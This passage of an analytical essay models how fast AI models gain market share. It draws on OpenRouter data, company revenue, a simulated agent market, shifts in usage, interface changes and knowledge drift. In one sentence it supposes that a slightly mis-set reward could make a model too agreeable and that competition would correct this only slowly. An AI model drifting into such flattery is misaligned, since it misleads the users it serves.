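t = (1/s) × ln[q₂(1 − q₁) / (q₁(1 − q₂))]

A model's share takes (ln 99)/s, or about 4.6/s, to rise from 1% to 50%. With s = 0.1 a week, that is 46 weeks, and the rise from 50% to 99% takes another 46. Anthropic retired several of its 2025 models after about a year, so a model that gained share at this rate would match its rival's share only a few weeks before retirement.

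If total use is growing quickly, model A can overtake model B by attracting more of the new users, even if B loses none. The equation does not explain why A grows faster. In biology, s reflects inherited differences, but a model's growth also depends on its price, its advertising and whether a product offers it by default. Any two measurements of a share give a value of s, but it is only an average over the time between them.

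### Shares on OpenRouter

The best public data on shares come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to hundreds of models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Open-weight models from China rose from a low of 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. If that rise took a year, s was about 3.6 a year, or 0.07 a week. This estimate is probably too high, because it compares the lowest week with some of the highest, and the average share over the year was 13%.

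Open-weight models of all origins had about a third of tokens by late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium, but the share then rose. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports, from OpenRouter records, that open-weight models had 84% of tokens in the first week of data, in January 2024, and 48% in April 2026. Open-weight models therefore lost most of their share and later regained some of it, so s changed sign at least once. An average over the whole period gives closed models an advantage of about 0.8 a year and hides this reversal.

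Open-weight models' share of spending fell from 48% in January 2024 to 15% in April 2026, although their share of tokens was rising by then. A type of model can therefore be spreading by one measure and declining by the other. Token counts better reflect how much work a model does, while revenue matters more to whether its developer can afford a successor.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the tokens that AI models process worldwide, and Borri and colleagues think it over-represents developers and sophisticated users. Changing models is also unusually easy there. Shares probably move more slowly among companies that have built their software around one provider.

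### Models lose their place faster than companies

Borri and colleagues also measured how many of the ten most-used models and ten most-used companies were still in the top ten some weeks later. The figures are averages for the last 90 days of their data.

| Ranked by | Models, after 4 weeks | Models, after 12 weeks | Companies, after 4 weeks | Companies, after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 58% | 35% | 78% | 85% |
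| Spending | 70% | 35% | 92% | 80% |
| Requests | 87% | 80% | 91% | 90% |

About two-thirds of the leading models by tokens or spending dropped out of the ranking within twelve weeks, while at least four-fifths of the leading companies remained. The rise from 78% to 85% for companies is probably noise, since a top ten has few members and 90 days allow few comparisons. The ranking by requests changed much less, perhaps because one request from a coding agent can contain far more text than many short questions. A few heavy users can therefore push a model out of the token ranking even if many light users stay with it.

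Concentration also differs between models and companies. Economists often measure it by adding the squares of competitors' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by that sum gives the number of equally sized competitors that would be just as concentrated. Measured by spending, that number stayed at about ten for models from January 2024 to April 2026 but fell from five to three for companies. Customers were spreading their money over about as many models as before, but more of those models came from the same few companies.

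A new model often takes users from its predecessor. When a customer moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Opus 5 loses share and Opus 5.5 gains it, but Anthropic's share doesn't change. Selection among companies acts only on the differences that remain after each company has replaced its own models.

Temporary leads can also cancel out. Suppose two companies start with equal shares and take turns having the better model, each for eight weeks, with s = 0.1 a week in favour of the better model. The first company's share rises from 50% to 69%, then falls back to 50%. Neither company gains share in the long run, even though each model has a substantial advantage while it leads.

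Customers presumably move between model lines, such as Opus and Sonnet, faster than they change providers but more slowly than they move to a new version of the same line. They can change lines without changing provider, but lines differ in price and size, so the change is a bigger step than accepting the next version.

### Why some users stay

Most people who try a model on OpenRouter soon stop using it. Borri and colleagues followed accounts from the week they first used a model. In the twelfth week, 5.4% of accounts that had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8% for open-weight models. Companies kept somewhat more of their new accounts, from 6.4% for Meta to 12.8% for Anthropic. These figures give an account that sent one question the same weight as one that runs a business, so they mostly measure casual trials and are weak evidence of how fast established work moves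 between models.

Some groups of users stay much longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who began with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active five months later. Later adopters of the same models left sooner. The researchers suggest this is because each new model solves some problems that no earlier model could, and customers with those problems build their systems around it. They call this the "glass slipper" effect.

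The explanation is plausible, but they identified the loyal groups only after seeing the retention curves, and they could not see what users asked the models to do. They found no such group for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick. If the effect is real, s should fall as a model loses users, because those who can switch easily leave first and the rest are harder to attract to another model.

Users sometimes return to a model they had stopped using. Activity among people who began using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025 fell, then rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as users returning after trying alternatives, although people who work on occasional projects would produce the same pattern.

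A company that has tested a model on its own tasks, adjusted its prompts to it and worked out what it costs has reasons to keep it after a stronger one appears. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests this could explain why, in a sample of requests to open-weight models, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 together received more requests than the newer V3.2, but notes that proving it would require following the same customers before and after each release. Data on applications fit this explanation. The average OpenRouter account has used more than five models, but only 36% of applications used more than one in the latest month Borri and colleagues examined.

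*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and the personalisation built on it among the things that are hard to take to another provider. It argues that such obstacles to switching matter because closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 despite much higher prices. This evidence is weak, since switching on OpenRouter is relatively easy and customers may have found the closed models better. The paper also mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A single customer can therefore switch completely in one decision, and a model's market share changes smoothly only because many customers decide at different times.

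### Anthropic and OpenAI

Revenue allows a rough comparison between the two largest independent AI developers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. TNW's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same year. The selection coefficient is the difference between the two logarithmic growth rates:

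s = ln(17/1.4) − ln(2.9) ≈ 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4 a year

Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 29% to 63%, although OpenAI was growing quickly too.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners, such as cloud providers, differently. Anthropic includes the full amount that customers pay. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue also counted partner sales in full, and that OpenAI's usual method gives about $50 billion. If counting partner sales in full also raised OpenAI's latest quarter by 40%, Anthropic's share would be 55% instead of 63%.

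The effect on s is smaller. If the same 40% applied a year earlier, it would cancel out and s would not change. In the extreme case where OpenAI had no partner sales a year earlier, s would be about 1.1. The accounting difference makes the companies' relative sizes uncertain, but Anthropic clearly grew faster.

Growth was also less steady than a single value of s implies. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

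| Growing type | Compared with | Period | Change in share | s per year | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | All other models, by tokens | One year to late 2025 | 1.2% to nearly 30% | 3.6 | 1.3 years |
| Closed models | Open-weight models, by tokens | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | 16% to 52% | 0.8 | 6 years |
| Closed models | Open-weight models, by spending | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | 52% to 85% | 0.7 | 6 years |
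| Anthropic | OpenAI, by revenue | One year to the third quarter of 2026 | 29% to 63% | 1.4 | 3.3 years |

The first three rows come from OpenRouter and the last from company revenue. At 1.4 a year, the rise from 1% to 50% would take about 21 of the 57-day intervals between recent Opus releases. A company would sell many models in succession during that rise, so we could infer little about any one of them from the company's success.

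### Defaults and forced moves

Providers can move users to a new model far faster than users switch on their own. Suppose 80% of the people who use a chat product accept whichever model is the default. If the provider makes a new model the default, that model's share can jump from 1% to at least 80% in a day, even if no user has compared the two models or prefers the new one. With s = 0.1 a week, the same rise would take 60 weeks.

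Retiring a model also moves its remaining customers to another one, as when requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash began going to 3.8 Flash. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o before its removal, but this is partly because few people change the default, so it does not show that nearly everyone had judged another model better.

Selection among models favours flexibility only if users compare models and move to those that cope better with new conditions. Within a product, changes of default and forced migration can outweigh these choices, although the provider may still consider users' reactions when it chooses the next default. This affects OpenRouter's data less because customers there usually select a model by name. It also affects competition between companies less, because Google can move its customers from one Gemini model to another but not to Claude.

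### Selection, inherited learning and search

A company that is losing users can also improve its models, and theory suggests how much this changes the speed of adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three processes after a single, permanent change: selection among fixed types, selection combined with learning that descendants inherit, and a process that adds a deliberate search for improvements.

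In their model, every generation faces one of two conditions, and each individual takes one of two actions, a or b. Only individuals that took action a reproduce under the first condition, which occurs with probability p, and only those that took action b reproduce under the second. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction p of its members take action a. Splitting actions this way is a form of diversifying bet-hedging.

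Then p changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A small fraction of the population, q₀, already behaves in the way that suits the new value, and the rest still behaves in the old way. The adapted lineage's average advantage in logarithmic growth per generation is

Δ = p_new · ln(p_new/p_old) + (1 − p_new) · ln[(1 − p_new)/(1 − p_old)]

Δ is therefore the selection coefficient with time measured in generations.

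If the best value moves from 0.3 to 0.7, Δ is 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. Under selection alone, a rare adapted lineage with starting share q₀ needs about ln(1/q₀)/Δ generations to become common enough to affect the population much. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. For a lineage that starts at 1%, the delay is 4.6/0.34, or about 14 generations. If a generation were the 57 days between Opus releases, that would be just over two years.

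With inherited learning, the poorly adapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. This removes the seed penalty, because the population can adapt even if no member starts with the right behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the lineage is halfway to the new optimum after about seven generations.

Learning starts faster than selection, but its long-run rate is higher only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.29 here. With λ = 0.1, both take about 22 generations to recover 99% of the growth the population loses to poor adaptation. Selection catches up because the adapted lineage keeps its full advantage until it has taken over, whereas each step of learning is smaller than the last.

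The third process adds search. In each generation, the lineage produces n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, and learning continues from the one an evaluator picks as best. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best value moves from 0.4 to 0.6, only 1 in 10,000 individuals is adapted at the start, λ is 0.1, and a variant can close at most half the gap. Removing 99% of the lost growth takes 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 with search using one variant per generation. Using ten variants reduces the time only to 3.9 generations, because even the best variant can't close more than half the gap.

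Learning also weakens selection, because the better-adapted lineage loses its advantage as the other improves. In the 0.3 to 0.7 case, selection alone eventually takes the better-adapted lineage from 1% of the population to nearly all of it. If its rival learns with λ = 0.1, it typically stops between 5% and 6%. The population still adapts fully, mainly because most of its members have changed rather than because better-adapted ones have replaced them. This supports the idea that fast retraining, whether through online training or a new release, leaves little time for selection among rival models.

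Selection still matters when a developer improves its models towards the wrong target. Lo and Zhao show that more search then only brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. A lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows it, but this can take a long time if the error is small. If the best value is 0.7 and the evaluator's target is 0.6, the correct lineage has an advantage of only about 0.02 per generation, so it would need more than 200 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population. Competition would probably be slow to correct a slightly mistaken reward, such as one that makes a model a little too agreeable.

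The model leaves out several features of the AI market. Conditions change once and permanently, so there are no swings that could favour flexibility. There is no mutation, so selection alone can't produce adaptation if the right behaviour is absent at the start. Learning always moves toward its target, and λ is constant, although a real developer might get better at improving its models.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao's companion paper, uses the same basic framework and states that individuals live for one generation, reproduce and die, so generations do not overlap. Successive Opus models do overlap, however, so a better-adapted successor competes with several of its predecessors as well as with its rivals.

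Selection can be slow when advantages are small. In three cases simulated in the companion paper, populations of AI systems took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the mix of behaviour that selection favoured. At 57 days per generation, even 600 generations would take more than 90 years. Selection that slow could matter only for something that reproduces much more often than companies release models, such as short-lived agents that copy one another's instructions.

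### A simulated market of agents

An experiment from October 2026 shows how fast selection can act on such agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which combined multiplication and subtraction of five-digit numbers.

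Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors, and the model that reworded it had no information about the market. The agents did not know the payment rules either, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

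A third set of populations had no payments, and each round the program replaced two random agents with reworded copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Share of the largest lineage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
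| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Prompts to work step by step and check calculations spread in the market with fines, while prompts to answer at once without any reasoning spread in the market with token charges. Accuracy collapsed in the market with token charges, although nothing rewarded wrong answers, because agents that write less also calculate less reliably.

In the random version, which had no selection, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more thorough, which may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. The collapse under token charges is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this tendency.

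These changes took very few generations. An average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round in the market with fines and 1.99 in the market with token charges. Over 25 rounds, that is enough to replace the population about 0.9 and 2.5 times, respectively. Selection was fast because it was severe. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

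The share equation gives a rough selection coefficient for the most successful lineages. Each of the 20 founders started with 5% of the population. Under token charges, the largest lineage ended with 93% on average, which implies s = 0.22 a round. But the same calculation gives 0.09 for random replacement, where no lineage had any advantage. If we pick the winner afterwards and measure its growth, s is positive even when only luck was involved. The estimates for Anthropic and the Chinese open-weight models have the same bias, because their growth is what drew attention to them. Luck matters less when a share depends on the decisions of many thousands of customers, but it can still affect which company has a very good model in a given year.

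The payment rules stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment produced specialists and did not test whether swings in the rules favour flexible agents. Such a test would have to overcome low variety and quick bankruptcies. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. If the rule had then switched to fines for errors, agents with 10% accuracy would have lost an average of 350 units a round. An agent with 1,000 units would typically have gone bankrupt within three rounds and been replaced by one with a reworded copy of another prompt that told agents not to show their reasoning.

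## How fast users, tools, competitors and rules change

Conditions change for real models, unlike the payment rules in that simulated market. Some change in seconds, as when a button moves while a model is deciding whether to click it. Others, such as the ages of a chatbot's users, take a year or more to shift noticeably. Most changes that companies and researchers have measured are trends or lasting jumps. The clearest recurring swings follow the calendar, especially the working week and the school year.

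### Users and tasks

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. OpenAI counted 700 million later that year, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026. If these figures are comparable, at least 30% of the users in August 2026 had arrived within about a year.

New users change a model's conditions only if they want different things from existing users. We can measure how much the mix of uses has shifted by adding up the percentage points gained by every category that grew. If work falls from 60% to 50% of use and personal use rises from 40% to 50%, a tenth of the mix has shifted. The last column of the table shows how long a shift of a tenth would take at the average rate for the period.

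| Use | Period | Change in share | Time for a tenth of the mix to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Non-work use from 53% to 73% | 6 months |
| Claude.ai conversations | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | Coursework from 19% to 12%, personal use from 35% to 42% | 4 months |
| Claude Code sessions | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | Fixing code from 33% to 19%, operating software from 14% to 21%, writing and data analysis from about 10% to 20% | 3.5 months |
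| OpenAI's users in organisations | Aug 2025 to June 2026 | Users of the Codex agent from almost 0% to 17% | 6 months |

These times are approximate, because finer categories would show more change and because change is rarely steady. The ChatGPT figures come from an OpenAI study that *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites as background to its work on Microsoft's Copilot.

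The figures for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's models. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and that part should reverse every year. It also mentions that sign-ups rose from about February and brought in more casual users, a change that looks more like a trend. Two samples are too few to determine how much each contributed. Subtracting the other categories leaves work's share unchanged at 46%. Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in earlier samples, so people were asking for mostly the same things in different proportions.

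Use by different customers of the same company can also change in opposite directions, so a model that serves all of them has no single set of users to adapt to. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, but rose from 28% to 33% of Anthropic's API traffic between August and February. Automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of API traffic in three months.

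*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, reports that the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October and April. The decline in fixing code may be partly a result of better models, which leave fewer mistakes to fix. Multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. Replacing models is therefore one cause of changing conditions. Potts's hypothesis has no such feedback, because the evolution of baboons did not change the African climate.

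The requests a model receives can change because existing users change their habits or because new users bring different ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that trends among Bing Copilot users reflected differences between people who started at different times, not changes in individual users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This seems to suggest that individuals do change, but the number of tasks a person has ever tried can only rise, so it is weak evidence that people's usual requests had changed. If individual habits are fairly stable, a model that suits its current users can keep suiting them, and most of the pressure to change comes from new users.

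The countries and ages of users change more slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the Dominican Republic and Haiti climbed the most, at nine places each, and Japan rose eight. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 or older increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points in the year to mid-2026, an unusually fast change. These trends differ between companies. ChatGPT is spreading to countries that adopted it late, while the 20 countries that use Claude most intensively increased their share of its use per person from 45% to 48%.

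### From people to agents

The largest recent trend is the move from conversations with people to work by agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, doubling on average at least every 65 days. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

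How far the shift has gone depends heavily on what we count. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT in the four weeks before 11 June 2026:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the share of organisational users on Codex at just above zero in August 2025. If Codex's share of tokens was also near zero then, its share of the organisations' output grew by ten percentage points about every seven weeks. Individuals still normally use models through conversation.

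The two products overlap. ChatGPT used an outside tool in 21.9% of its turns and Codex in 60.3%, so some of the work counted as conversation is partly agentic, and vice versa. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells both products. But the direction of the result agrees with other evidence. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports an analysis of OpenRouter data by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

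Codex use has grown fastest outside programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly users had grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales since February, but only fivefold among engineers. Legal and sales started with very few users, so their growth rates are a poor guide to the total amount of work. Still, the growth means that a model chosen mainly for writing code may soon be used to draft contracts.

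So far, the share of work done by agents has only increased in these figures. Organisations could still return to plain conversation with models if agents proved too expensive or caused serious accidents.

### Swings that follow the calendar

Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day for its June Economic Index report and found that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. About 15% of the mix of uses therefore shifts every Saturday and back every Monday, roughly twice as much as shifted on Claude.ai between November and February. Claude Code users also do less work on the internal parts of software on weekends and more on games and automated trading.

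Use also follows a daily cycle. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. Some yearly events are very brief. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax return deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed at about that level on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

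The school year is a slower cycle. Traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% in June 2023, and Futurism reported the theory that students had stopped using it for the summer. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that seasonal patterns normally appear only once an app is mature, because rapid growth hides them. The dip seemed to return in 2025. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) describes a steep fall in early June and a recovery as the new term approached, and TechRadar reported a surge in September.

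The 2025 reports rely on OpenRouter, which sells model access mainly to developers and does not carry conversations from ChatGPT itself. That makes it a poor source of data on students, so the reports are weak evidence about the cause. Costa-Gomes and colleagues provide better evidence because they classified what people asked. In 37.5 million Copilot conversations between January and September 2025, science and language learning became less common in the summer months, while entertainment became more common. They excluded business accounts, so the change is not simply due to offices emptying for the holidays.

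They also found less regular changes when they combined 30 topics with 11 purposes and ranked the pairs each month. On computers, creating art and designs held third and fourth place for two months and then left the top ten, possibly because image generation was briefly fashionable. Over nine months, 20 pairs appeared in the top ten on computers, compared with 11 on phones, where searching for health information came first every month. Conditions for the same product can therefore be fairly stable on one device and changeable on another.

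Irregular changes come closer than the weekly cycle to what variability selection requires. But with all these changes, the request usually shows what the user wants, so a model can help with a recipe, for example, without knowing that it is Saturday.

### Tools and interfaces

Changes to tools are mostly sudden and permanent. OpenAI publishes dates for the features it removes from its API, as it does for models:

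| Feature | Announcement | Closure | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API, for building assistants | 26 Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Beta version of the Realtime API, for live speech | 15 Sep 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 239 |
| Original local shell tool, for running commands | 17 Nov 2025 | 12 Feb 2026 | 87 |
| Videos API, for generating video | 24 Mar 2026 | 24 Sep 2026 | 184 |
| Agent Builder, for designing agents | 3 June 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 180 |
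| Evals platform, for testing models | 3 June 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 180 |

A company that used the first version of OpenAI's Assistants API from the start had to rewrite its software twice in less than two and a half years. OpenAI released a second version in April 2024 and closed the first that December. In March 2025 it introduced the Responses API, which was meant to take over all the features of the Assistants API, and it closed the second version in August 2026. OpenAI never restored an earlier version, so there was no point in keeping the old code.

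Most of this adjustment happens in the customer's software. The same model can answer through the Assistants API or the Responses API, and its weights don't have to change when OpenAI closes one of them. The original shell tool is a partial exception, because only one model could use it and OpenAI withdrew the two together.

Anthropic's removal of sampling parameters had a similar effect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a parameter called temperature determines how strongly the software favours the most probable ones. Lower temperatures make answers more uniform. Anthropic removed temperature and two related parameters, top_p and top_k, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so requests that include them now fail.

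Users of the newest models met this change earlier, because older versions of the API already reject any non-default setting for Claude 4.7 and later models. The first of those models probably came out in April 2026. Customers could avoid the change for a while by keeping an older model. Anthropic recommends controlling behaviour through the prompt rather than these settings, which moves a task from the surrounding software to the model. This gives an advantage to models that follow instructions well, but the new arrangement is permanent and does not alternate with the old one.

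Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. A server that offers a tool supplies a written description of what the tool does and what inputs it needs, so a model can use a tool that did not exist during its training. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers by December 2025.

The first four versions of the protocol are dated 5 November 2024, 26 March 2025, 18 June 2025 and 25 November 2025, about four months apart on average. The March version let software combine several requests into one batch, and the June version removed this option 84 days later. This is one of the few interface changes that developers have reversed. But ordinary software, rather than the model, handles the batches, so the reversal would not have favoured a model with more flexible weights.

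Agents that operate websites and apps face much faster changes. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes tests in which the screen changes while an agent is thinking. A balloon drifts away, a login code expires, or a trading signal reverses. In one test, the agent has to click a notification that disappears after 1 to 16 seconds. An agent that takes 5.1 seconds to respond fails when the limit is four seconds, although it would succeed if the clock stopped while it was thinking. The agent has to respond faster or check the screen again before it acts, because no update to the model's knowledge could prevent this failure.

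### Competitors

For a model in service, the most regular change is that competitors become cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it halves every 3.2 months:

ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years

By the end of a model's one-year service life, a rival could match its original score for about 8% of the original cost. Even in the 57 days between recent Opus releases, that cost would fall by about a third. A provider can cut the price of an old model, but the cost of the computing power needed to run it limits how far.

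Individual tests can differ greatly from this average. According to Epoch AI, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. A customer whose task resembles that test would have had a much stronger reason to change models than the average suggests.

Leads at the top of capability rankings have probably become shorter. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, GPT-4 led for more than ten months, from May 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Recently, Anthropic has released a new main model every 57 days on average and OpenAI every 65 days, which together makes about one release every 30 days. If every release took first place, a lead would last about a month, or less counting other companies' releases. Many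 releases do not take first place, so the 30-day interval does not measure how long leads last.

New AI models are usually better or cheaper than old ones, so the standard a model has to meet tends to rise even when companies take turns in first place. A company may lose and regain the lead several times, but a fixed model that has fallen behind will not return to the top merely because time passes.

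### Rules

A rule can change what a model has to do, or it can ban the model. Flexibility may help a model meet new requirements, but it doesn't help with a ban.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). If the two models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their earliest retirement dates imply that Anthropic released them three days before the order.

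The withdrawal completely reversed conditions and lasted about 5% of a normal one-year service life. Customers who depended on the two models had to switch immediately, without the notice that Anthropic gives before a retirement. The order concerned how advanced the models were, so a more specialised model of equal ability might have been treated the same way. As Lawfare's title suggests, the episode may also have been part of a lasting change, in which companies in practice need government approval before releasing their strongest models.

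OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and issued a much longer version in February 2025. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation.

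This was a lasting jump in the standard, but it did not necessarily change how any model behaved. A new specification affects a model already in service only if OpenAI retrains the model or changes the instructions that accompany requests. It has more influence on the next model, because the people who train that model use it as their target. New specifications therefore affect models mainly when one model replaces another.

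The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages set in advance. Bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, less than nine months before they were due, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

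The stages were six to twelve months apart, while the proposed postponement was 16 months. A company that chose a model in 2025 to meet the original deadline could have retired it before the postponed deadline arrived. The Act mostly places duties on companies, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, so a model's flexibility is only part of what compliance requires. So far, the Act has brought deployed models a series of abrupt, lasting changes on an uncertain timetable. The dates have moved, but the rules have not alternated between strict and lenient.

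### Does a fixed model get worse?

Changing conditions matter to selection only if they affect how well models perform. The simplest way a model can get worse is that facts change after its training. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as drifted if the correct answer today differs from the correct answer at the model's training cutoff, the latest date its training data cover. If an office has changed hands since the cutoff, a model asked who holds it may name the current holder, a past holder, or somebody who never held it. Of the two wrong answers, only a past holder's name is a sign of outdated knowledge, because the model may have invented the other.

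Early research by Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models did worse on texts from further beyond their training period, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which examines questions about laws that change. On FreshBench, a later benchmark, newer models were more capable, but their performance on questions about the future often declined faster. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), models also became less accurate over time at predicting the next day's news.

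Not every kind of task shows this decline. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluated several leading models on questions made from scientific papers from before and after their cutoffs. Performance usually fell after the cutoff when the questions asked for missing words from the papers, but it did not fall when a language model had turned the same papers into questions that took several steps to solve.

The difference probably arises because a model may remember the wording of papers in its training data. This inflates its score on predicting missing words in those papers but not in newer ones. The lower score on newer papers does not mean that the model has become worse at science. Drift is therefore likely to do more harm in work that depends on specific, changeable details than in work that depends mainly on reasoning.

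Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, and a new version of a library may rename a function or change the inputs it accepts. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the functions it tracked were added, removed or altered across those versions.

Models scored about the same on stable functions in every version, but their scores on changing functions fell as the versions got newer. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changing functions than on stable ones. Telling the models which version to use did not help. Giving them documentation with the function's name removed improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models could use the information but did not connect a version number with what they had learned about that version.

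Cipollone and colleagues found that the models' training cutoffs did not explain the decline, although it looks like the result of ageing. The cause may be that less public code exists for recent versions, so the training data contains fewer examples of them even when they came out before the cutoff. If so, even a newly released model may be poorly adapted to the newest tools, and replacing an old model would solve only part of the problem.

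The models in this test could not look anything up. A coding agent can read the documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it does so only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If an old function still runs without an error, nothing prompts the agent to check. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) adds that a model given the correct documentation may not follow it. It cites an earlier test in which 25% to 38% of the relevant function calls that models wrote used functions that developers had marked as obsolete.

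In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how website redesigns affect models' success at web tasks. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The first five run from the early web to the present, and the sixth has a plain, minimal design. The content and tasks stayed the same, so any difference in success came from the design and the steps it required. They trained small open-weight models on examples of successfully completed tasks from one or more versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that one of these models, Qwen-3 4B, completed.

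| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
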